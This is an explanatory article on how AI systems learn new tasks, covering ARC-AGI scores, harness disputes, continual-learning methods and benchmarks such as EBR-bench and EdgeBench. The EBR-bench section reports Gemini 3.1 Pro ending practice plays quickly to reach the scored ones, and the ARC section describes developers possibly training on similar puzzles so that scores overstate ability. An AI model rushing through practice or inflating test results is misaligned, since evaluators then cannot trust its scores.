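Progress came from two methods that let a system do more computation on each puzzle. One was reasoning, which OpenAI's o1 and o3 models used on the test in late 2024. The other was test-time training, which, unlike reasoning, changes the model's weights. The system turns a puzzle's few examples into many by rotating, mirroring and recolouring the grids, trains a model on them briefly, and then answers. It can discard the changes before the next puzzle. This method scored 53.5% in the 2024 contest, and *The ARC of Progress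 towards AGI* (2026), a survey, reports a slightly higher 55.5% for the team MindsAI.

ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025. It has the same format, but its puzzles combine several rules and take people about 300 seconds each. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that the best entry in that year's contest scored 24% at $0.20 per puzzle, using test-time training on a 4-billion-parameter model.

ARC Prize's claim that humans can solve 100% of ARC-AGI-2 means that, of the nine or ten people who usually tried each puzzle, at least two solved at least part of it. The LessWrong post *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* calculates from ARC Prize's data that the average participant scored 53% or lower, and notes that GPT-5.2 had already scored higher. By November 2026, ARC Prize's *Results* listed GPT-6.2 at 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2.

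It's unclear how much of that progress was learning on the spot. Language models receive the puzzles as grids of digits, and the foundation's prompt doesn't mention ARC or explain which colour each digit stands for. Yet Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think referred in its reasoning to "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)", which are the correct ARC colours. The *ARC-AGI-3* report takes this as strong evidence that the model had seen a lot of ARC data in training.

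A developer can prepare for the hidden puzzles without seeing them. It can have a model invent millions of similar puzzles and solve them, keep the solutions that a program confirms, and train on the reasoning behind them. After enough of this training, few puzzles of that kind are really new to the model. The foundation believes this happened with both tests, whether or not anyone intended it.

### Games without instructions

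ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with 135 small games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and has at most seven kinds of action: five keys, an undo button and a click on a chosen cell. Nothing happens between turns, so reflexes don't matter. No one explains what the keys do or how to win, so the player has to find out by experimenting.

Each game has several levels. The first is easy and serves as a tutorial, and later ones combine what the player has learned. The designers avoided letters, numbers, recognisable pictures and conventions such as green for "go", and relied only on concepts that people acquire very early, such as the idea that objects persist and bounce off each other. They also required that random play solve a level no more than once in 10,000 tries. Of the 135 games, 25 are public. ARC Prize tests commercial models on 55 hidden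 ones and keeps the other 55 for its contest.

The designers invited members of the public to a testing centre in San Francisco, where about ten people tried each game once, without instructions. A game qualified only if at least two of them finished every level, so "solvable by humans" again describes the group. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists results for 342 attempts at the public games, which are easier than the hidden ones. Adding up the rows of its table shows that people completed the game in 145 of those attempts, or 42%. All ten players finished the game r11l, but only 2 out of 14 finished bp35.

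The score measures how many actions a system needs. If $h$ is the human baseline for a level and $a$ is the number of actions the AI took, the level score is

$$S = \min\left(c,\ \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^{2}\right)$$

where $c$ is a cap. If the baseline is 10 actions, an AI that takes 10 gets 100%, one that takes 20 gets 25%, and one that takes 100 gets 1%. The last case is only an illustration, because official runs stop an AI at five times the human number of actions on a level, where it would score 4%. A level that the AI doesn't finish scores zero. Later levels count for more, in proportion to their number, so in a game with five levels the last is worth a third of the total.

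At launch, the baseline $h$ came from the second-best human player on each level, and the cap $c$ was 100%. In April 2026 ARC Prize switched to the median player because it had found that luck played too large a part in the second-best result. It also raised the cap on a single level to 115%, so that a very good result on one level could make up for a slightly weak one on another, although the score for a whole game still can't exceed 100%. The change raised scores by only about half a percentage point, but "better than humans" now means better than the median player among those who completed the level, which leaves out people who gave up or got stuck.

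### From below 1% to 100% in eight months

In March 2026 the best frontier model on ARC-AGI-3, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. The main results since then are below, all on the hidden games for commercial models. The standard harness is the same for every model, while a provider adapter uses the developer's own features for managing a long conversation.

| Model | Month in 2026 | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
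|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5% | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

The standard scores in the last three rows come from *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), a news report on the results that the foundation announced on December 4. ARC Prize's own list gives 97.7% for Fable 5.2 without naming the harness. That figure presumably comes from an adapter, since Fable 5.2's standard score is 81.2%.

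In spring 2026 the foundation analysed 160 games played by GPT-5.5, which scored 0.43%, and Claude Opus 4.7, which scored 0.18%. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* describes a game in which the player must line up a bucket of paint and dip it to copy a picture. By the sixth move, Opus 4.7 had found that one key rotated the bucket and another poured the paint, but it never combined the two facts into a plan. The models also mistook new games for old ones. GPT-5.5 took a game about combining keys for the arcade game Breakout and wasted its moves trying to hit bricks that weren't there. In both of these early failures, the useful observations were in the context window, but the model drew the wrong conclusion from them or none at all.

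Newer models got further by writing down how a game worked. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Opus 5 translated games into algebra and worked out equations for reflections without being prompted. GPT-6 Astra invented a compact notation for each game and used it to record positions, rules and the order of planned moves. In a separate test that let it run code, it wrote small programs for a maze game, including one that predicted the guards' movements and another that compared such predictions with what happened.

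Astra also used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. These figures come from a run with the adapter at the highest reasoning setting, which scored 98.6%; the 99.9% score came from a lower setting. The baseline is the median number of actions among people who completed each level, so Astra's advantage over a typical participant, including those who failed, was larger.

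OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would score 48% on the public games, which is consistent with the completion rate of 42%. By this measure, current models have passed the human standard for learning a short, unfamiliar game. It is less clear whether they are superhuman, because a gifted player might also need only half as many moves as a typical successful player, and ARC Prize hasn't compared Astra with the best human on each level.

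The score can't settle this because a cap keeps it from registering much play above the human level. Without the cap, finishing a level in half as many actions as people take would earn 400%. *momom2's shortform*, a critical forum post, argues that the metric amounts to a yes-or-no test of whether a system matches good human players, and that its designers set it up to produce a contrast between 100% for people and under 1% for AI. The foundation's own findings give the first charge some support. The foundation had expected AI systems to solve levels but need far more exploration than people. Instead, once a frontier model understands a game, it generally plays about as efficiently as a person, so the score mostly depends on whether the model reaches that understanding. The second charge is partly fair, because the 100% for people means that at least two out of about ten finished each game,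 while the AI figure is for a single system playing all of them.

### The dispute over harnesses

OpenAI raised the problem of the harness in July, before Astra, when GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.8%. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports, from the records of play, that the official harness deleted the model's private reasoning after each move and kept only the moves and some brief notes. When the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also began to drop the oldest messages. The model had to work out the game again at every turn, and eventually it could no longer see its own early moves.

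OpenAI then turned on two settings it uses in its own products. One retains the private reasoning from move to move, and the other, compaction, replaces an overlong history with a summary. On the 25 public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as many tokens. The company reported the combined effect of the two settings, so the experiment doesn't show how much each contributed. The 38.3% also can't be compared with scores on the hidden games, although The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* put it next to Opus 5's 30.2% on those games.

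ARC Prize kept the harness simple partly because, with a good enough harness, the score may reflect the cleverness of the people who built it. The *ARC-AGI-3* report gives the example of a harness that researchers at Duke University designed around three of the public games. The harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of another game, tr87, but on the game bp35 the model scored 0% with or without it. ARC Prize also argued that a future AGI wouldn't need outside help to approach a new task.

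Unlike the Duke harness, OpenAI's settings contain nothing about the games. Chollet accepted this distinction in a reply that The Decoder reported. He ruled out harnesses built for the benchmark but allowed general settings that any customer can use. He conceded that scores are harder to compare when companies use different settings, but found that acceptable as long as everyone reports the settings and the cost. ARC Prize now publishes both scores.

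Other critics objected to how people used the numbers. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* says that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although the two models had played under different conditions. The fair comparison is 62.7% with 7.8%, still a very large improvement. TNW adds that the 99.9% score came from a model combined with software, while OpenAI sells the model, but also that the adapter uses documented features that any developer can call.

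ARC Prize's full results for Astra show how much the harness matters:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

With the standard harness, the model did worse with a little private reasoning than with none. A likely explanation is that the harness carries forward only the model's visible reply. When private reasoning is off, the model has to think in that reply, so it keeps its conclusions. With the adapter, the amount of reasoning hardly mattered. A model with reasoning turned off has little private reasoning to retain, so the adapter's better handling of the game's history probably accounts for much of the gain.

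The adapter gives the more relevant result on whether a system can learn a game while playing it, because the people in San Francisco could remember their thoughts from one move to the next. A player who couldn't would learn very slowly. The standard harness tests more narrowly whether a model writes down the right notes, and it is useful for comparing models from different companies.

### What the score leaves out

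ARC-AGI-3 counts only actions that affect the game. A system can reason for any length of time between moves, or simulate thousands of moves in code, without lowering its score. Human thinking time doesn't count either, but people can't buy more computing power to think with.

Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 games. ARC Prize paid its human participants about $13 per game attempted, plus $5 for each success. If people had completed 42% of the games, as they did with the public set, each solved game would have cost about $35. An AI that needs half as many moves but ten times as much money is a fast learner only where moves are the scarce resource. Moves may be scarce for a robot that can break things or in a laboratory with expensive samples, but they aren't in most office work.

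Unlike most work, the games also have fixed rules and a definite way to win, and they usually take a person less than ten minutes. ARC Prize cited such limits when it said it was not claiming that Astra is AGI. Faisal reports that the foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require new ideas.

The ARC-AGI-3 score doesn't account for previous training, although Chollet's definition of intelligence counts experience against a system. This omission is the hardest to correct for because an outside tester can't see what a company has used to train its model. Anyone can get the public games and recordings of people playing them, and a developer could generate many similar games to train on. The designers tried to limit the benefit of such training by making the hidden games different from the public ones.

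Some evidence suggests that the skill carries over to other games. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol won a randomised daily challenge in Slay the Spire 2, which came out after the model's training data ended. But the game is a sequel to a popular one, so much of what Sol needed to know may already have been in its training text. The published results don't show how much of the jump from 0.5% to 100% came from better learning in general and how much from practice on similar games.

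### What very small models can do

Practice on this kind of puzzle alone can get a small model to a high score. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a transformer with 75 million parameters. Dwarkesh Patel estimates that a frontier model has 5 trillion, tens of thousands of times as many. The developers trained the small model on ARC puzzles and altered copies of them, with no pretraining on ordinary text, and built the two-dimensional layout of the grids into its design. With two tries at each puzzle, it solved about 76% of the ARC-AGI-1 public evaluation set. Training it and generating all the answers took a little over four hours on one graphics chip.

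Cognizant concludes that a good representation of a problem can replace a lot of scale. The result also weakens ARC-AGI-1 as a test of general intelligence, since a program that can't read a sentence gets a score that once seemed to require a frontier model. The same approach solved only about 17% of ARC-AGI-2, so skill at the simpler puzzles didn't carry over well even to harder ones in the same format.

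Systems that use even less show how much can be learned from a few examples alone. CompressARC starts with an untrained network for each puzzle and trains it on that puzzle alone, so it can't have memorised anything from other puzzles. It solves 20–34% of ARC-AGI-1 and about 4% of ARC-AGI-2, according to ARC Prize. Case and Danger's program AlexNot, described in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, uses no neural network. It searches for a short set of instructions that reproduces the examples, and it scores 13.3% on the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles at a cost of $0.000035 each.

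Systems specially prepared for the puzzles have since scored much higher. In the contest that ended in December 2026, entries had to run without internet access, and their makers knew the format of the puzzles in advance. The winner, Yi-Chia Chen, scored 91.25% on the hidden ARC-AGI-2 puzzles using open-source AI, according to the winning team's press release, *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize*. The best score a year earlier was 24%. Faisal reports that Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 contest with 72.56%, slightly more than GPT-6.2 Astra scored with the standard harness, though on a different set of hidden games.

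A high ARC score is therefore good evidence that a system can solve ARC puzzles, but weaker evidence of how it would handle an unfamiliar kind of task. To address this, the foundation tries to keep specially prepared systems off its official leaderboard. Testers can inspect a harness for such preparation, but for a commercial model they have to rely on the developer's account of what it was trained on.

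## Learning from experience after release

A language model that does a job for a year doesn't become much better at it, as a person usually would, because its weights stay fixed while it works, and in-context learning helps only while the relevant text stays in the context window.

Developers can save conversations and use them to train the next version. That takes months and produces one model for all customers, so it doesn't teach the model how a particular firm files its invoices. A model would learn this through *continual learning*, which means getting better over a series of tasks after release while keeping earlier skills.

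A company could in principle keep training a model after releasing it. But millions of people use the same weights, so something false or private that the model learned from one of them could reach all the others. Testing would also be harder because, as Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) points out, a model that keeps learning could gain dangerous abilities after it has been tested and released. The oldest obstacle is the way neural networks learn.

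### How new training damages old skills

Suppose a model has only two weights, its estimates of the price of a coffee, $c$, and of a slice of cake, $k$. Both start at zero. Task A consists of receipts for one coffee and one slice of cake, which always come to 6. The penalty is the squared error:

$$(c + k - 6)^2$$

Both weights affect this penalty equally, so training raises both to 3, and the model predicts every receipt in task A correctly.

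Task B consists of receipts for a coffee alone, which come to 5. The penalty is now $(c-5)^2$, which doesn't depend on $k$, so training raises $c$ to 5 and leaves $k$ at 3. The model has learned task B, but it now predicts 8 for a coffee and a slice of cake.

| Training | $c$ | $k$ | Coffee and cake (correct: 6) | Coffee alone (correct: 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task A | 3 | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| Task A, then task B | 5 | 3 | 8 | 5 |
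| Both tasks mixed | 5 | 1 | 6 | 5 |

The last row shows that the model can do both tasks. Training on B alone misses that solution because the penalty measures only errors on B. Researchers call the resulting loss of A *catastrophic forgetting*. Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described it in 1989, in a small network that learned to add one to a number and then lost the skill while learning to add two. A language model has billions of weights, rather than the two in the example above, but its skills also depend on shared weights.

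Mixing old examples with new ones prevents most of the damage, but it requires keeping the old data and paying to train on it again for every update. Developers can afford this for a new version of a model, but hardly for everything each customer wants to teach it.

### Notes and long histories

The simplest remedy is to leave the weights unchanged and have the model write notes, which the harness later puts back into the context window. Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind says four AI agents beat Minecraft in 27 hours* describes a team of agents, all running on Gemini 4 Argon, that worked this way. When a fireball destroyed items they had dropped, they worked out the cause and wrote rules to prevent a repeat. They also saved 42 small helper programs for later use. They still died 605 times before they killed the final boss.

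Notes help a model only if it records useful lessons in a form that applies to later tasks, and then acts on them. Some skills, such as swimming, are also hard to convey in words.

The alternative is to keep the whole history in the window, so that nobody has to predict which parts will matter. This takes more computing, because the model attends to the whole history with every new token, and the window eventually fills up. ByteDance Seed's *EdgeBench* (2026), a set of day-long tasks, compared Claude Opus 4.8's performance on 42 tasks with windows of 200,000 and a million tokens. The model could save files in both cases. With the larger window, it scored 5.8 points higher on a 100-point scale after two hours and 4.4 points higher after twelve, so the files evidently didn't make up for everything lost from the smaller window.

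### Changing the weights

Updating a model's weights would let it retain lessons without rereading them. Several recent methods aim to do this, and each addresses a different part of the problem.

In *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025), Zweiger, Pari and colleagues had a model write its own training material. The model read a passage and wrote out what followed from it, and a program then trained the model on that text. Reinforcement learning rewarded the model for material that led to better answers afterwards. After training on its own material, the model answered 47% of questions correctly without seeing the passage, compared with 33.5% after training on the passage alone. But as it trained on more passages, it got worse at answering questions about the earlier ones.

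Lin and colleagues tried to reduce forgetting in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025). They gave a model a layer with a very large number of memory slots, of which each token uses only a few. When new facts arrive, training changes only the slots that those facts use much more than ordinary text does. After the model learned a batch of new facts this way, its score on older questions fell by 11%, compared with 89% when all the weights were trained on the same facts. However, these facts were fairly simple, and learning a job involves much more than learning facts.

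In 2025, Google researchers led by Ali Behrouz proposed *nested learning*, in which parts of a network change at different speeds. The fast parts absorb the current text, and the slow parts hold knowledge meant to last. Their test model, Hope, did better than ordinary transformers of similar size, but the largest version had only 1.3 billion parameters. Different skills still share weights in the slow parts, so the design may delay forgetting more than it prevents it.

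*Continual backpropagation* addresses a different failure, in which a network trained on one task after another gradually loses its ability to learn. Dohare, Sutton and colleagues reported this loss in *Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2024). One of their networks learned to tell two kinds of image apart, then two others, and so on. Its accuracy on a new pair fell from 89% early in the series to 77% on the 2,000th pair, about what a far simpler linear model achieves. Continual backpropagation resets a small share of the least useful units to random values at every step. This keeps the network able to learn but does not protect what it learned before.

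All the tests that follow use models with fixed weights, so they measure learning through notes, histories and summaries. In *Continual Learning Bench*, Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026) say they want to add weight-changing methods as researchers develop them for realistic settings.

### Thirty plays of an obscure board game

Earthborne Rangers is a card-based game in which the player explores a wilderness and pursues objectives. Epoch AI built a test around it, EBR-bench, because models are unlikely to have memorised such an obscure game and because it requires very little spatial reasoning. The test covers the first five days of the game's campaign, which take an experienced person two to four hours, and counts how many of 21 objectives the player achieves.

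In the version published on July 1, 2026, each model played 10 or 30 times in a row. It had the rulebook, a card database, a map and a place for notes, and was told that only the last fifth of its plays would count. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro ended with about the same scores they had started with, far below the 20 objectives of an experienced human player. The modest improvement in models over the previous year came only from higher starting scores.

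Most of the shortfall came from one tactical weakness, which was failing to avoid damage. Damage in this game removes cards from the player's deck, and the day ends when the deck runs out. An expert loses about 0.6 cards a round and gets about 15 rounds a day, while a player moving at random loses 3.5 and gets about 5. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 lost 2.1 cards a round, got fewer than 8 rounds, and didn't improve with practice.

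The models also experimented very little. There are 32 basic types of deck, and the best deck can score perhaps twice as much as the worst, but the models spent at least half, and in some cases all, of their practice plays on a single type. Gemini 3.1 Pro ended its last four practice plays as quickly as it could to get to the ones that counted.

To find out whether poor notes were the problem, Epoch AI gave the models a guide containing all the advice an experienced player could think of. With the guide, the models completed only 2 to 3.5 more objectives, so they also had trouble acting on good advice. A later guide with step-by-step instructions helped more.

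Generality Labs, an outside auditor, praised the game that July but criticised it as a test of learning. It found that the models filled their notes with anecdotes instead of strategies and left contradictions in them. It suggested forcing the models to reorganise their notes regularly. Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* explains that the organisation refused because keeping one's own notes in order is part of the ability it wants to measure.

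Further experiments showed that scores depend heavily on when a model's history is compacted. GPT-5.5 scored 13.3 percentage points higher, or nearly three objectives, when compaction began at 250,000 tokens instead of near the limit of its context window. Claude Fable 5 scored 11.9 points lower with the earlier compaction. A long history therefore helps some models and hinders others, even in the same game.

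### Whether GPT-6 Astra learned the game

In September GPT-6 Astra became the first model to get a perfect score in more than half of its attempts, according to Epoch AI's *Benjamin Ou*, a page that lists the researcher's reports. It did so with one card that lets a player bypass much of the game, including managing fatigue and travel. Other models had used the card without seeing its full potential. The strategy was legitimate, since the best human player in Epoch AI's study had also exploited the card. Epoch AI banned it anyway because it wanted to test more than the discovery of a single trick. Several other leading models scored about the same with or without the card.

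A high score after ten plays could come from practice or from a strong start. To separate the two, Epoch AI also gives each model a two-play run and tells it to score as high as possible immediately. The *learning score* is the best score from the last two plays of the ten-play run minus the best score from the two-play run.

In Generality Labs' audit, these learning scores were either negative or indistinguishable from zero. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 had gained five objectives from the extra practice in one setting, and other frontier models had gained two to three. Epoch AI's page on the benchmark gives no learning score for Astra by name. If Astra is one of those other models, it gained two or three objectives from practice, and most of its lead came from playing better to begin with.

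The comparison may miss some fast learning. If a model finds the powerful card in its first play and exploits it in the second, the short run already includes the benefit, so the model's learning score is near zero. But most people would call someone who worked out the winning strategy in one evening a quick learner.

Epoch AI also recruited 15 people from its staff's personal and professional networks, two of whom dropped out early. It paid them $30 an hour for up to 60 hours, with bonuses for high scores, and gave them the same information as the models. The best participant achieved all 21 objectives. Since the release of Astra, frontier models have on average done better at this one game than the median participant and have occasionally equalled the best. It is harder to tell whether the models improve as fast as people do, because the human learning scores compare each person's last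 plays with their first, and the players knew the first ones wouldn't count.

### Subtracting what a model could do anyway

Asawa and colleagues built Continual Learning Bench around this distinction. It has six tasks, including database queries, sales forecasts and poker, and each is a series of problems that share a hidden structure. In one, a model answers 40 questions about a database of product reviews whose tables and columns have cryptic names. Prices are in cents for electronics and in dollars for everything else. The model may make up to 15 exploratory queries per question, and its reward is the fraction it doesn't use. Halfway through, the tables get new names and formats, so some of what the model has learned is no longer true.

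The *gain* on a problem is the reward with the accumulated history minus the reward of the same system starting fresh on that problem. To compare tasks, the benchmark divides the average gain by the room for improvement:

$$\hat g = \frac{\bar r_{\text{history}} - \bar r_{\text{fresh}}}{r_{\max} - \bar r_{\text{fresh}}}$$

For example, if the maximum score is 1, a system that averages 0.40 when it starts fresh and 0.55 with its history has gained 0.15 out of a possible 0.60, or 25%. A system that was excellent from the beginning and learned nothing would have a gain of zero.

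The table shows results for two of the models. Total reward measures a system's overall performance, with zero set at the score of GPT-5.4 without any history.

| Model | How it kept its experience | Total reward | Gain | Cost of a run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Full history in context | 22.3% | 25.4% | $30.40 |
| | Claude Code, with automatic summaries | 19.0% | 23.9% | $38.60 |
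| | Its own notepad | 3.5% | 18.2% | $31.50 |
| GPT-5.4 | Full history in context | 20.1% | 20.1% | $18.40 |
| | Mem0, which stores and retrieves short memories | 15.1% | 20.2% | $18.30 |
| | Codex, with automatic summaries | 6.6% | 14.6% | $27.20 |
| | ACE, which maintains a playbook | 4.6% | 8.6% | $62.80 |
| | Its own notepad | 8.0% | 7.8% | $14.30 |

Asawa and colleagues conclude that plain context beats dedicated memory systems, and it did on total reward for both models. On gain, however, Mem0 tied with the full history, and the margins of error are several points wide, so the case against memory systems is weaker on that measure than their conclusion suggests. The more expensive methods clearly weren't worth their price.

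Averages also hide large differences between tasks. Claude Code captured 65% of the possible gain in sales prediction and 44% in the database task. In a set of epidemiological studies, the system with the best overall results learned almost nothing, although experts had confirmed that the pattern existed. False correlations seem to have misled it.

The models often formed a wrong belief early and kept it despite feedback. To check for this, the benchmark separates the first problem after each change of conditions, where only old knowledge can help, from later ones, where the model has had new feedback. Sonnet with a notepad was best at carrying old knowledge across a change, but adapted less well afterwards. GPT-5.4 with its full history adapted better afterwards, but carried over almost nothing. None of these models is among the strongest at the end of 2026, and newer ones may gain more,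 as they did on EBR-bench.

### Twelve hours on one problem

EdgeBench gives a model at least 12 hours on each of its 134 tasks, which include scientific data analysis, large software projects and machine-checked proofs. The tasks take human experts 57 hours on average. The model can test its work any number of times and can also submit a version to a hidden judge, which returns a score or a diagnosis.

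The average score rises quickly at first and then more slowly. After two hours Claude Opus 4.8 had 39.0 points out of 100. It had 45.7 after four hours, 49.8 after eight and 51.3 after twelve. For every model tested, a simple curve fits the average over all the tasks almost perfectly:

$$S(t) = \frac{S_{\max}}{1 + (t_{\text{mid}}/t)^{\beta}}$$

$S_{\max}$ is the level at which the score flattens out, $t_{\text{mid}}$ is the time the model needs to get halfway to that level, and $\beta$ sets how abruptly the score rises. Progress on individual tasks is much less regular. In one task, a model had to reconstruct the first detection of gravitational waves from the original measurements. Only 27 of its 224 submissions noticeably improved its best score, but together those 27 raised it from 42.8 to 67.0.

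Scores of this kind record the best result so far, so they can't go down, and even blind guessing would produce a rising curve. *EdgeBench* therefore compares one continuous 12-hour run with the best of six fresh two-hour attempts. On 17 tasks, Opus 4.8 averaged 43.0 points in the continuous run and 36.1 with the fresh attempts. The difference of 6.9 points can't be due to the number of tries, but some of it may come from keeping half-finished work, since a program that takes five hours to write can't be finished in a two-hour attempt.

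The team defined a model's learning speed as the number of points it gained in two hours on 18 of the benchmark's tasks where models had similar scores at the first attempt. Learning speed rose about eightfold between GPT-5-Codex in September 2025 and GPT-5.5 in April 2026. A line fitted to the leading models shows it doubling roughly every three months.

A larger share of newer models' submissions brought an improvement, which suggests that they made better use of the feedback rather than simply submitting more often. But a model that knows more physics will also get more out of the same error message. Points gained in two hours therefore measure both learning and general problem-solving ability, and matching models on their first attempts only partly separates the two.

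### From one research problem to the next

An employee also takes lessons from a finished project to a new one. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (Qin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) tested in November whether five AI agents that do machine-learning research can do the same. Each agent worked through series of three to five related problems, such as forecasting traffic on different road networks, usually with 30 minutes per problem. In one condition the agent kept its conversation, files and code from one problem to the next, and in the other it started every problem from nothing.

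The study measures efficiency by averaging an agent's best score so far over the whole time allowed, counting zero until the first working solution. If an agent's first working solution scores 80, comes after 6 of its 30 minutes and is never improved on, its efficiency is 64. If that solution comes after 15 minutes instead, the final score is the same but the efficiency is 40. The table shows how many points each agent gained by keeping its experience.

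| Agent | Efficiency | First solution | Final result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | +21.3 | +1.8 | +0.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +20.9 | +7.0 | +7.6 |
| Claude Opus 5 | +7.5 | +1.3 | −0.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +6.1 | −1.0 | −0.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | +3.0 | +3.0 | +0.2 |

All five became more efficient, but only Sonnet 4.6 ended with clearly better results. Much of its 7.6-point gain came from a few problems, as its median gain was 1.3 points. Most comparisons rest on a single pair of runs, so small differences in the table mean little.

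Much of the benefit came from starting sooner. Kimi K3 produced its first working solution about 9 minutes earlier when it kept its experience. With final scores around 73, that alone adds about 20 points of efficiency in a 30-minute task. When the researchers discounted both the time to the first solution and its quality, the advantage disappeared for every agent. The agents had kept working code and procedures, but they showed no general sign of having become better at improving a solution.

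Qin and colleagues then tested the lessons on their own. In one series, agents started each problem afresh and received only cards with their own summaries of earlier experiments. For comparison, they sometimes received cards from an unrelated series. The relevant cards gave Opus 5 and both GPT models better first solutions than the unrelated ones, but made them less efficient afterwards. For Sonnet 4.6 the effects were reversed, and no agent's final result improved much. In one case, very specific cards led Sonnet to stick with a weaker type of model than it might otherwise have chosen.

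AgentCL, a benchmark Shu and colleagues published earlier in 2026, tests the same kind of transfer with controlled series of coding, research and reasoning tasks. Qin and colleagues cite it for the point that keeping experience doesn't always help.

### Why the results don't contradict each other

On EdgeBench the models improved for hours, while on EBR-bench in July similar models didn't improve over 30 plays. One reason is that on EdgeBench the work carries over from one attempt to the next. A program or a proof stays in its file, and if an experiment fails, the model can go back to the best version. In EBR-bench's board game, every play starts again from the first day. A model that has understood the value of avoiding fatigue still has to avoid it in every round, in situations it hasn't seen before.

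EdgeBench and Earthborne Rangers also differ in the feedback they give. EdgeBench's judge can point out which part of a model's analysis is wrong. In Earthborne Rangers, a poor result after five days might be due to the deck, the route or a careless fight on the second day, and the model isn't told which objectives count. The same contrast appears within Continual Learning Bench, where systems learned to predict sales but not to recognize misleading medical data.

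The research agents had clear feedback and could keep their files, but their problems were short enough for an agent without experience to catch up. The agents with experience were 24 points ahead on average a quarter of the way into the time allowed, but only 1.2 points ahead at the deadline. Experience would probably have mattered more for the final result if the problems had been too big to solve from scratch in half an hour, though the study tested longer time limits on only one series with one agent, and only up to an hour.

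The doubling of learning speed is a difference between one model and its successor, and it could occur even if models didn't improve at all within a series of board games. The two kinds of improvement began to correlate in the autumn, when models with better notes also got higher learning scores.

### Is continual learning a missing piece?

Patel made the best-known case that language models don't learn from experience as people do in a June 2025 essay. He compared using a language model to teaching the saxophone by letting a student play one note badly, sending the student away, and giving written instructions to the next one. No instructions would be good enough for a newcomer to play well on the first try. People are valuable at work, he argued, because they build up context and learn from small failures. His later essay on learning on the job presents that ability as the next big breakthrough,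 so he expects AI companies to close the gap.

Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning and a co-author of the work on continual backpropagation, went further in a September 2025 interview with Patel, calling large language models a dead end. He argued that they learn to predict what a person would say and have no goal in the world that would let them find out whether an action was right. He wants systems that learn continually from the results of their own actions, with no separate training phase.

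Dupoux, LeCun and Malik also propose a new design in their 2026 paper *Why AI Systems Don't Learn and What to Do About It*. The design is based on how children and animals learn, and combines learning from observation with learning from action. A third component would decide when to use each. At present, people make that decision when they choose a system's data and plan the stages of its training.

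Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, doubts that continual learning is a real barrier. He argued in early 2026 that broad training and what a model can learn from a very long context might be enough for most work, and that companies might well solve the rest within a year or two.

The autumn results on EBR-bench favour Amodei's side, because learning scores rose from about zero to between 2 and 5 objectives without any change to how models store what they learn. The July results better fit Patel's example of the saxophone student, because even an expert's written advice helped the models little. Sutton and the advocates of new designs can point to the research agents, which kept their experience but mostly failed to use it to improve their work. But the argument is about systems that spend months in one job, and none of these tests comes close to that. The longest runs on EdgeBench lasted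 72 hours.

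## Thinking speed, and copying what has been learned

Models need far more text than a person does, and often many more attempts, but a system that gets through its material thousands of times faster can still learn sooner, even if it learns nothing from most of that material. Speed here can refer to how long a system takes to read something, how long it takes to answer, or how long it takes to learn, meaning that it can still use the material when it no longer has the text.

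### Reading a book in four seconds

An adult who reads 250 words a minute needs 400 minutes, or about 6.7 hours, for a book of 100,000 words. For a language model, the same book is roughly 133,000 tokens. Epoch AI sent long prompts to several models, told them to reply with just the word "OK", and timed the first token of the reply. For GPT-6 Astra the results fit this curve:

$$T = 1.48 + 20.48\,x + 11.63\,x^2$$

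$T$ is the delay in seconds and $x$ is the length of the prompt in millions of tokens. With $x = 0.133$, the model replies after 4.4 seconds, which makes it about 5,400 times faster than the human reader. Replying "OK" takes no understanding, so the delay is only the time the model needs to process the book.

The model is this fast because the whole text is available from the start, so in each layer the chips can calculate the queries, keys and values for huge numbers of positions at once. The squared term in the formula comes from attention, which compares each token with all the earlier ones, so a text twice as long needs about four times as many comparisons. Some newer designs avoid most of this quadratic growth. The delay for Claude Sonnet 5 grows almost linearly with text length up to 900,000 tokens.

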